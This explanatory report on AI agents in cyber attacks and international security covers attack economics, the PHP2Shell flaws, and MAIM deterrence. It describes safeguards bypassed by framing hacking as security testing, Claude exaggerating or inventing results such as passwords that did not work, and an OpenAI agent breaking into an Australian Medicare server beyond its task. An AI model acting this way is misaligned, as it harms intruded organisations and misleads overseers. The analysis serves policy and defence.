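Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, but they failed. Chrome is evidently harder to attack at that price, though the result doesn't show how much harder. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and $100,000 is a small sum for an intelligence service. They don't say whether open-weight models will help attackers more than defenders overall.

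No AI provider's safeguards interrupted the experiment, which Epoch AI had presented to the model as a security exercise. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never worked against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Stronger safeguards would give only limited protection, because users can remove an open-weight model's safety controls, as *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) points out.

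### How cheaper attacks create more targets

An attacker who wants money will try a target only if the expected payment is larger than the cost:

smallest worthwhile payment = cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose an attempt on a small company takes a week of a skilled criminal's time, worth $2,000, and 5% of attempts lead to a payment. Only companies that would pay more than $40,000 are then worth attacking. If agents cut the cost of an attempt to $100, the threshold falls to $2,000, and dentists and family shops become worth attacking. Firms a tenth of the size are roughly ten times as common, so if payments are proportional to firm size, a 20-fold fall in cost makes about 20 times as many firms worth attacking.

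If the price of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold each year, an attack that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

SmarterArticles' *No Attacker, No Provider* (2026), drawing on a report by Anthropic, describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent to break into 17 organisations in about three months in 2025. The agent also helped write ransom demands based on what each victim could pay, some of them for more than half a million dollars. Criminals used to tailor demands only for their largest victims because it took so much time.

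In a mass attack like the one on Firefox, a single web page can affect every visitor. With 1,000 victims, building the attack costs a dollar per victim. Most of the remaining work is reading the stolen files to find something valuable, which agents also make cheaper.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers learned of two critical flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts them among the flaws discovered by AI. The PHP team scheduled a fix for 21 October and tried to keep the details secret until then.

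The details leaked, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from the following weeks. Amazon found that somebody had tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix, and that several groups seemed to be trying it in the hours before the release. Amazon could not tell how the first attacker had learned of the flaws, or whether any of these attempts would have worked on a real system. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), by the security company OffSeq, reports similar requests to the company's decoys about 16 hours before the fix. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and other organisations temporarily limited access to their sites.

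Within days, attackers took control of a researcher's decoy server, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no wave of break-ins by late October. PHP's developers announced another flaw on 23 October and left the fix for a routine update because the flaw affected only sites with an unusual configuration (The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026)).

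The security firm Dream found what appeared to be a Chinese AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some in an environment affiliated with the US government. OffSeq also lists break-ins to devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and says millions of servers remained vulnerable after the fix came out.

Irei asks whether the security industry overreacted. Tsai passes on one explanation for the limited damage, which is that the attack depends on a predictable arrangement inside the server that traffic on a busy site keeps disturbing. Quick repairs also helped. The hosting company DreamHost installed the fix across its entire network, so its customers were protected without having to do anything. These two causes are hard to separate, so the small number of victims is weak evidence that the alarm was unnecessary. The leak is a clearer warning, because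 AI had let defenders find the flaws first and they lost much of that advantage before the fix was ready.

### State-sponsored hackers

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. This is the best-known early case of a government using agents for hacking. The group got the model to do the work by presenting it as legitimate security testing, and broke into a small number of the organisations.

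Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making only four to six important decisions in each campaign. If people do 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many campaigns. The true gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made them up, so people had to check them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

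Anthropic could see this campaign because the attackers used its service, and it closed their accounts. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own chips leaves no record with an AI company. Open-weight models were much weaker at hacking in 2025, but Z.ai has since trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was slightly behind both on a test of building attacks.

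State hackers seldom need a target to pay, so they already attack organisations that criminals would ignore. They are limited instead by a shortage of skilled staff, and much of what they steal goes unread for lack of analysts. More agents would let them watch thousands of minor officials and suppliers as closely as they now watch a few ministers.

### Have attacks increased?

If agents had already made hacking much easier, more people should be noticing its effects. Epoch AI, working with Ipsos, polled US adults in June 2026, around the time Claude Fable 5 appeared, and again in September. The share who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably rise (Edelman, *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*).

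The poll results are useful evidence against the idea that a stronger model immediately causes a crime wave, but polls can miss a moderate change. If each poll had 1,000 respondents and 10% reported an incident in June (both figures are invented), the September figure would have to reach almost 13% for the increase to be statistically significant. The polls also ended before the PHP leak and only weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

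A larger problem is that the polls cover only individuals. Agents might be used mostly against companies and governments, whose staff would not report a break-in at work as something that happened to them. Victims of espionage often never find out, and someone whose hospital records are stolen may not hear about it until a year later.

Reported attacks using AI have risen. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 cases in 2025 in which attackers used AI or probably did, and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November, about 2.5 times the 2025 rate. AI carried out part of the attack itself in 79 of the 2026 cases, compared with 13 in 2025. In the others it only helped people, for example by writing messages or faking a voice.

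The database covers only cases that somebody noticed and published, and interest in AI hacking has grown enormously. Only 57 of its 289 cases since 2023 were reported by two or more independent publishers. It could also miss more attacks as hackers move to models that no company monitors.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Cyber incidents nearly tripled in six months as AI tools spread* (2026) repeats an estimate by a firm called Rand Group that incidents rose from 3,500 to almost 10,000 a year within six months. The estimate deserves little weight because the article takes it from a social media post and doesn't explain what counts as an incident. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't necessarily contradict Epoch AI. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so 6,500 extra attacks on organisations would not show up in a poll unless many of them affected large numbers of people who knew they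 were affected.

Agents seem to be doing more of the work in cyber attacks, but the harm to ordinary people had not visibly grown by September 2026.

### The case for defenders

Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it. They also have more computing power, since the largest software companies own or rent most of the world's AI chips. AI developers can give defenders new models early, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the partners found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

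Claude Mythos found 271 previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided that defenders can write fixes and get them to users quickly.

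The increase went well beyond one browser. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counts about 1,300 serious flaws that major organisations disclosed in June 2026, around 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, which limits what a large team of agents can achieve but helps defenders. If a developer has already searched a program with one model and fixed what it found, an attacker using the same model will mostly look in the same places and find little. The attacker needs a better model or far more attempts. Developers who always get the best models first could therefore stay ahead, even against attackers with many agents.

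The length of defenders' head start depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that these models are now four to seven months behind in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In that time, defenders could search a browser for flaws and fix them, but they couldn't replace the software in a power station.

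### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one flaw to get in. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that agents could find, and defenders fix 95. If attackers have an independent 20% chance of finding each of the other five, they have a 67% chance of finding at least one. Defenders would have to fix 99 of the 100 to bring this down to 20%. Assuming independence is too pessimistic when both sides use similar models, but it becomes more realistic each time attackers get a better model.

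Firefox shows how hard it is to fix every flaw. Six months after Mozilla's enormous repair effort in April, the browser still contained the unpublished flaw that Epoch AI exploited in its attacks.

Finding more flaws also leads to more published fixes for attackers to study. If attackers could turn June's 1,300 disclosures into attacks at the rate Mythos did with Windows fixes, they would have about 500 new attacks. The real number would be lower because many of those flaws are in obscure products or are harder to exploit, but attackers would still have many to choose from.

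People remain a bottleneck for defence. When Anthropic sent Mozilla more than 100 bug reports early in 2026, Mozilla had to pull in several engineering teams to confirm and fix the bugs, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Developers test each fix before releasing it because a faulty one can break the program for millions of users. A criminal whose unreliable attack fails loses nothing and can try again elsewhere.

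Defenders' lead in computing power gives them only a limited advantage. Chips shipped through 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents. If attackers had a thousandth of these, they would have 1.9 million working around the clock. Defenders might have a hundred times as many, but most organisations would not be running them, and machines that nobody updates would stay vulnerable however much computing power defenders had.

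These arguments apply to different systems and periods. Over the next year or two, attackers will probably gain more from additional agents, because they can use a new ability on the day they get it while defenders wait for users to install fixes. Later, software with well-funded developers and automatic updates could become considerably safer than it is today, because each search for flaws leaves fewer to find. Developers can speed this up. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them faster than the weekly schedule that Firefox and Chrome now follow.

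### Who is worst placed?

Old devices would most clearly become less secure. Bogaart and colleagues note that phone operating systems and the software inside routers have patch gaps too. Many such devices also stop getting updates years before their owners replace them. Factories and hospitals have a similar problem with machines they cannot easily switch off for an update.

Small open-source projects are also in a weak position. A library that two volunteers maintain in their spare time may be part of thousands of commercial products. Agents can send the volunteers a hundred bug reports in a week, some of them wrong, and attackers can use the same agents to search the code for flaws. Large companies that depend on the library could pay for the repairs, but each would prefer that another company paid.

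Some website owners can't install a fix even if they want to. The PHP flaws affected versions going back to 5.4, released in 2012, but the fixes that OffSeq lists begin with version 7.4. Owners of sites on older versions have to upgrade PHP first, which may mean rewriting part of the site.

The most vulnerable countries are probably those that have put public services online but have few security specialists and a lot of outdated equipment. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a criminal group, working without AI agents, attacked its finance ministry and other agencies. Cheaper attacks would also make smaller governments worth attacking.

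The United States has more to steal and a lot of ageing infrastructure, but it also has most of the computing power and the companies that decide who gets new models first. Countries without early access may have to wait until a model is public, when attackers can use it too. Open-weight models shorten that wait, since a ministry can use GLM-5.3 to search its own software for flaws, but it would still need people to fix them. A government with few engineers would probably benefit more from moving its public websites to a host that installs fixes for all its customers at once than from running another thousand agents to look for flaws.

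## Would more agents shift the balance of power or make conflict likelier?

A state that can run more agents than its rivals can put more work into industry, science and its armed forces. Analysts disagree about how much power this brings and how quickly. Both affect the risk of war, because a government that expects to fall too far behind to catch up has a reason to act while it still can.

### Power through economic strength

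In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior security experts, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that broad technologies and long-run economic change have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. For example, inventors developed the marine chronometer for merchant shipping, but it also let navies work out their longitude, and countries that had been safe from European fleets soon became vulnerable to them.

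On this view, agents make a country stronger by making it richer and speeding up its science. For example, the United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class submarines, which deter a nuclear attack only while an enemy cannot find them. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times as fast from 2030, then by 2040 navies would have methods that would otherwise have taken a century to develop, and the last of the 12 submarines would not yet have made its first deployment.

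A rich country can still be weak. In 1839, China probably had a much larger economy than Britain, but it lost the First Opium War. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects military strength to depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, training data and the political and organisational ability to use them. Ferguson reports that Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, while the Pentagon plans to produce 300,000 by 2027, which Ukraine would use in two to four weeks. A larger supply of agents would not build the factories needed to raise production.

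### Power through adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that inventing a technology matters less than spreading it through the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States pulled ahead economically because it used machine tools in far more industries. A century later, Japan dominated several branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, where more businesses made good use of computers.

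Ding assumes that a general-purpose technology brings benefits only after firms have reorganised around it, which takes large numbers of competent engineers and not just a few brilliant ones. If so, China's official targets for adopting agents could matter more than its shortage of chips. Several of the experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed think the same is true of armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast who can't eat because their "jaw is wired shut".

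The main weakness of this account is that Ding's examples took decades and involved technologies that workers had to learn to operate. Agents take instructions in ordinary language and could help a company redesign its own work. If that makes adoption fast and easy everywhere, skills will matter less and the number of chips will matter more. The Pentagon's experience suggests that adoption isn't easy yet, since staff there built a huge number of custom agents but seldom used them.

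### Power through a short research lead

Agents might also give one state a sudden and lasting advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state whose AI took over AI research could turn a lead of months into what they call a strategic monopoly. A state's power would then depend on how capable its AI was and how many chips were available to run it. Hendrycks and Khoja add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such a state might develop missile defences or cyberweapons good enough to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons.

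The closest precedent, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, gives this theory little support. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin or building its own bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that superintelligence is more than a single weapon, because a state that had it could keep producing new weapons faster than anyone could copy them.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could get far enough ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could widen a small gap very quickly, and that governments cannot stake their security on AI companies being wrong about this. This is a reason for governments to prepare, but not evidence that the gap would widen. Even a state with brilliant weapon designs would need time to build and test the weapons,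 and its rivals could steal the designs in the meantime.

### What is a tenfold lead in agents worth?

Suppose two states have equal models, economies and armies, but one runs ten times as many agents. Would that shift the balance of power? Pruet and colleagues ask almost the same question about computing power and conclude that nobody can answer it yet. Rough calculations show that the three theories give very different predictions.

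The growth section's formula for scarce tasks gives an estimate of the economic effect. If agents do 30% of the tasks in the state with fewer agents, the other state's economy would be 16% to 37% larger when tasks are hard to substitute for one another (σ of 0.3 to 0.5), and twice as large when tasks are easy to substitute (σ of 1). Even 37% would be a serious advantage in a long rivalry, though it would take years to build up.

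Ding's theory implies that the lead could disappear. If one state has 100 million agents but uses only 5% of them well, and the other has 10 million and uses half well, each has 5 million useful agents. The first state would regain its advantage only as its firms and armed forces learned to use the rest.

Having fewer agents would matter more in a research race. If a state with ten times as many agents and chips as its rival did AI research only twice as fast, it would be a year ahead after one year. If its better models then sped up its research further, the gap would keep growing. The rival could narrow it by copying published methods, using open-weight models or stealing secrets.

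The advantage from extra computing power may also grow in jumps. Pruet and colleagues give the example of planning, where a move that looks good can prove to be a trap several steps later. If each decision has ten options and an agent examines every combination, it needs ten times the computing power to look one step further ahead. The extra step usually changes little, but it is decisive if it reveals the trap.

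So far, the evidence fits Ding's theory best. In a single day, American AI chips can already produce several times as much text as all the books ever written, according to Pruet and colleagues, yet that output has not visibly changed the foundations of national power. However, this evidence comes from before AI research is fully automated, so it cannot rule out a sudden lead afterwards. A government that fears such a lead may act on that fear, even if it is mistaken.

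### When would a weaker state strike first?

In the simplest case, one state leads in AI, and the other can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI by force. Pruet and colleagues explain that if AI improves gradually, the weaker state has little reason to attack, because war would hurt it more than falling somewhat behind. It has a much stronger incentive to attack if the leader could gain a decisive advantage almost overnight. They don't predict whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly.

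The following formula, which is the author's own, makes the trade-off explicit. An attack looks better than waiting when:

q × L × e > C

Here q is the chance that the rival becomes dominant, L is the harm this would do to the government considering an attack, e is the share of the danger that an attack would remove, and C is the harm that government would suffer from attacking, including retaliation. Suppose C is 20, L is 100 and an attack would remove half the danger. The government would then prefer to attack if it thought the chance of dominance was above 40%. If L were only 30, an attack would never make sense, because it would prevent at most 15 in harm and cause 20.

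The formula also shows how states could reduce the danger. Credible promises not to exploit a lead lower q and L. Spreading computing power over many sites lowers e. But the weaker government will act on its own estimates of these numbers, which may be based on poor intelligence.

Data centres would be tempting targets. On the earlier estimates, a 1-gigawatt site could hold about 590,000 chips and run 200,000 to 600,000 frontier agents. Destroying it would remove as many working hours as 0.8 to 2.5 million full-time employees work. As hospitals, banks and armies came to rely on agents, an attack would harm civilians more and be more likely to provoke retaliation. That should discourage attacks in peacetime, but the same reliance would make the site a more valuable target once a war had begun.

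### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use this temptation as a deterrent, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that aggressively sought sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as missile strikes on data centres.

The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM states would strike before a rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

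To make the system less dangerous, states would tell each other what would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They would also build data centres away from cities and eventually allow inspections. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what the plan's supporters call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human involvement.

#### What critics say

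In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) doubts that states can watch each other well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but a better algorithm is hard to detect, and DeepSeek's R1 model seems to have surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress could also come in bursts and at many separate laboratories, which would make it harder to track. Spies who monitored a rival's project could also steal from it, which would give the rival another reason to hide it.

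Arnold gives examples of two kinds of mistake that poor information can cause. In one, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence and order sabotage. In the other, they miss a real breakthrough. If each of two states had only a 1% chance of a serious false alarm each month, the chance of at least one within five years would be 70%.

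Other critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who say that a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals sabotage it, so it might as well continue and hope they don't. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond.

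*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere. It adds that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, since past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that any such balance would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making powerful AI easier to build. The paper concludes that both a race and a deterrence regime raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and that it is unclear which raises the risk more.

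Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that vague warnings can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals haven't said exactly which attacks would qualify, but nobody has taken down the American power grid.

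Hendrycks and Khoja are right that governments will be tempted to sabotage whether or not they adopt a doctrine about it. But large numbers of agents make the doctrine harder to apply, because the same chips could run agents for customers one week and automated research the next. The safest parts of the proposal are the talks and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would accept these without the threat of sabotage, and whether they're right is probably the most important question about the plan.

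### Judging a rival's agents

Counting a rival's agents is much harder than counting its missiles. A satellite can show that a 1-gigawatt data centre is operating, but not which model it runs. The site might run as few as 200,000 agents with Claude Fable 5, or as many as 18 million with a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro. A software update could multiply the number overnight without changing anything a satellite can see.

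Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track two measures. The first, National Inference Compute, is the rate at which a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. The second, Compute Mobilization Latency, is the time from a decision to use the country's chips for a national purpose until they are ready. A state with fewer chips might do better in a short crisis if it could redirect them within hours while its rival spent weeks negotiating with private companies. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that such negotiations can fail.

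Both measures would be useful to a government studying its own country, but outsiders could only guess at them. A cautious military planner would therefore assume the worst about a rival and ask for more chips, and the rival's planners would have to work out the reason for that increase. Publishing approximate figures would help, though each side would wonder what the other had left out.

Agents could also change what states can keep secret. Pruet and colleagues think AI might infer what a government is hiding from information that isn't secret, while discoveries made by AI could happen inside data centres that outsiders can't see into. Each state might then know more about its rival's current plans but less about what weapons the rival will have in five years.

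### Crises that move faster than leaders

AI agents that detect threats and propose responses within seconds could pressure leaders to act before they have time to reconsider. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, several of President Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to bomb the missile sites. They reconsidered during almost a week of debate, after which Kennedy announced a naval blockade.

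Suppose two states face each other at sea. On each side, agents take five minutes to assess the other's latest move and propose a response, and an officer takes five more to approve it. Each exchange of moves then takes 20 minutes. If a president needs two hours to consult ministers and call an ally, the two forces could go through six exchanges before the president decides anything. Each response might be reasonable by itself, but together they could bring both countries much closer to war than either leader wanted.

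Faster analysis can also give leaders more time. If the enemy's next move is eight hours away, staff who finish their assessment in one hour instead of six give leaders five more hours for debate. Agents could look for innocent explanations of a radar signal or work out how a rival would interpret a response. This helps only if neither side feels it must use the time saved to act sooner.

### The Medicare breach

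An international crisis could also begin with an act that no government ordered. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was using the agent internally without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that the government released to parliament.

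The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. But the sequence would have looked a lot like espionage to a security team, because the intruder tried one government system, failed and moved on to the next.

Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach at the time, and OpenAI took 83 days to report it. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing earlier agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

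Australia and the United States are close allies, so the consequences were mainly diplomatic. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). If the agent had entered a Chinese military server during a dispute over Taiwan, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect the US government.

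#### How many accidents would more agents cause?

If agents cause accidents at a steady rate, the expected number is:

incidents = incidents per agent-hour × agent-hours

A hundredfold increase in agent-hours therefore requires a hundredfold lower rate just to keep the number of incidents constant.

OpenAI's review gives a very rough idea of the current rate. By 26 September, the company had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had gone too far on their websites during training and testing (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). Four of them were Australian government bodies. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the company began a broad review after its models accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

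OpenAI told Australian officials that its review covered "billions" of runs. If we guess that there were 2 billion runs and that each lasted ten minutes, roughly one organisation was affected for every 3.3 million agent-hours. The table applies that rate to agents running nonstop for a year.

| Concurrent agents | At OpenAI's rate | At a tenth of the rate | At a hundredth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
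| 3 million | 7,900 incidents | 790 | 79 |
| 30 million | 79,000 | 7,900 | 790 |
| 300 million | 790,000 | 79,000 | 7,900 |

The figures in the first column are probably far too high for ordinary use, because the agent that broke into the Medicare site lacked the usual safeguards and other agents in the review may have lacked them too. The review may also have missed cases, and those it found probably ranged from trivial to serious. The comparison between rows is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the starting rate.

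Very few of these accidents would affect relations between states. But if one in 10,000 involved a system that a nuclear-armed rival considered vital, 3 million agents would cause slightly less than one such accident a year, and 300 million would cause 79.

If the number of agents grew 4.6-fold a year, as capacity recently did, the accident rate would have to fall by 78% every year to keep the total number of accidents constant. Safety work benefits greatly from the fact that a single correction can improve every copy of a model. But a flaw in a new version would also affect every copy, so the formula leaves out the risk that many accidents could happen at once and look like a coordinated attack.

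Companies can lower the rate by restricting agents' internet access and permissions, and by learning from earlier failures. OpenAI has introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). But nobody has shown that companies can lower the rate a hundredfold. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

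### What could states agree on?

The most ambitious idea is to limit computing power or require states to report how much they have. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity and cooling, and Hendrycks and Khoja list ways to check them, such as AI-assisted inspections and chips that confirm their own location. Arnold objects that some of these tools don't exist yet. Even a count of chips would leave room for cheating, since Epoch AI's highest estimate of the number smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest.

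Ferguson goes further and calls reliable verification nearly impossible, because developers can hide or falsify software and training data. He applies this to a treaty on AI safety and to a ban on lethal AI drones. The objection is strong for drones and for open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but weaker for data centres that use as much power as a city. States could therefore verify a limit on very large sites much more easily than a limit on agents or on what they do.

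Governments could also promise to reserve certain decisions for people. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. States could extend this rule to decisions to attack each other's nuclear command systems, power grids and large data centres. A foreign inspector couldn't confirm that the rule would hold in a crisis, and a hurried officer might approve whatever an agent proposed. But leaders would give up little by making this promise, since few want a machine to start a war.

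The easiest of these steps is for states to notify each other of incidents. After Chernobyl in 1986, states agreed to warn one another about nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. A similar agreement on agents would let a government quickly say that an intrusion was an accident and share the records that support this. A hostile state could misuse the agreement by passing off espionage as an accident, so victims would still need to investigate for themselves.

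A reporting deadline would solve only part of the problem, and companies would also have to monitor agents while they run. A British bill would require operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. If OpenAI had faced a similar rule from 12 August, Australia would have heard about the breach four weeks earlier, but almost eight weeks had passed before OpenAI documented it.

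| Commitment | What other states could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on large data centres | Satellite images, power use, inspections | Smuggled chips and small sites |
| Limits on numbers of agents | Operators' records, if inspectors can see them | Changes of model, agents on private computers |
| Human control of set decisions | Written procedures, joint exercises | What officers do under pressure |
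| Notification of incidents | Victims' own records | Intrusions that nobody has noticed |

#### The Manchester Compact and the White House accord

The United Kingdom will chair the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

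These aims cover much of what the Medicare breach showed was missing, but they are too general to verify. They don't define an incident, set a deadline or specify who may inspect what. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which may fill some of the gaps. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says the plan needs both the United States and China to join. On the estimates given earlier, those two countries have more than 80% of recently added AI computing power, so a compact without them would leave out most of the world's agents.

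The United States has so far relied on promises from companies. According to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

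Audits under the accord could make American agents safer, which would also benefit other countries. But China has little reason to be reassured by the accord, because none of the six companies is Chinese and voluntary commitments to the White House give foreign governments no right to see an auditor's findings. The American and Chinese governments could start with a much smaller step by each setting up a contact point, staffed day and night by people who can receive a warning about a runaway agent and know whom to alert.
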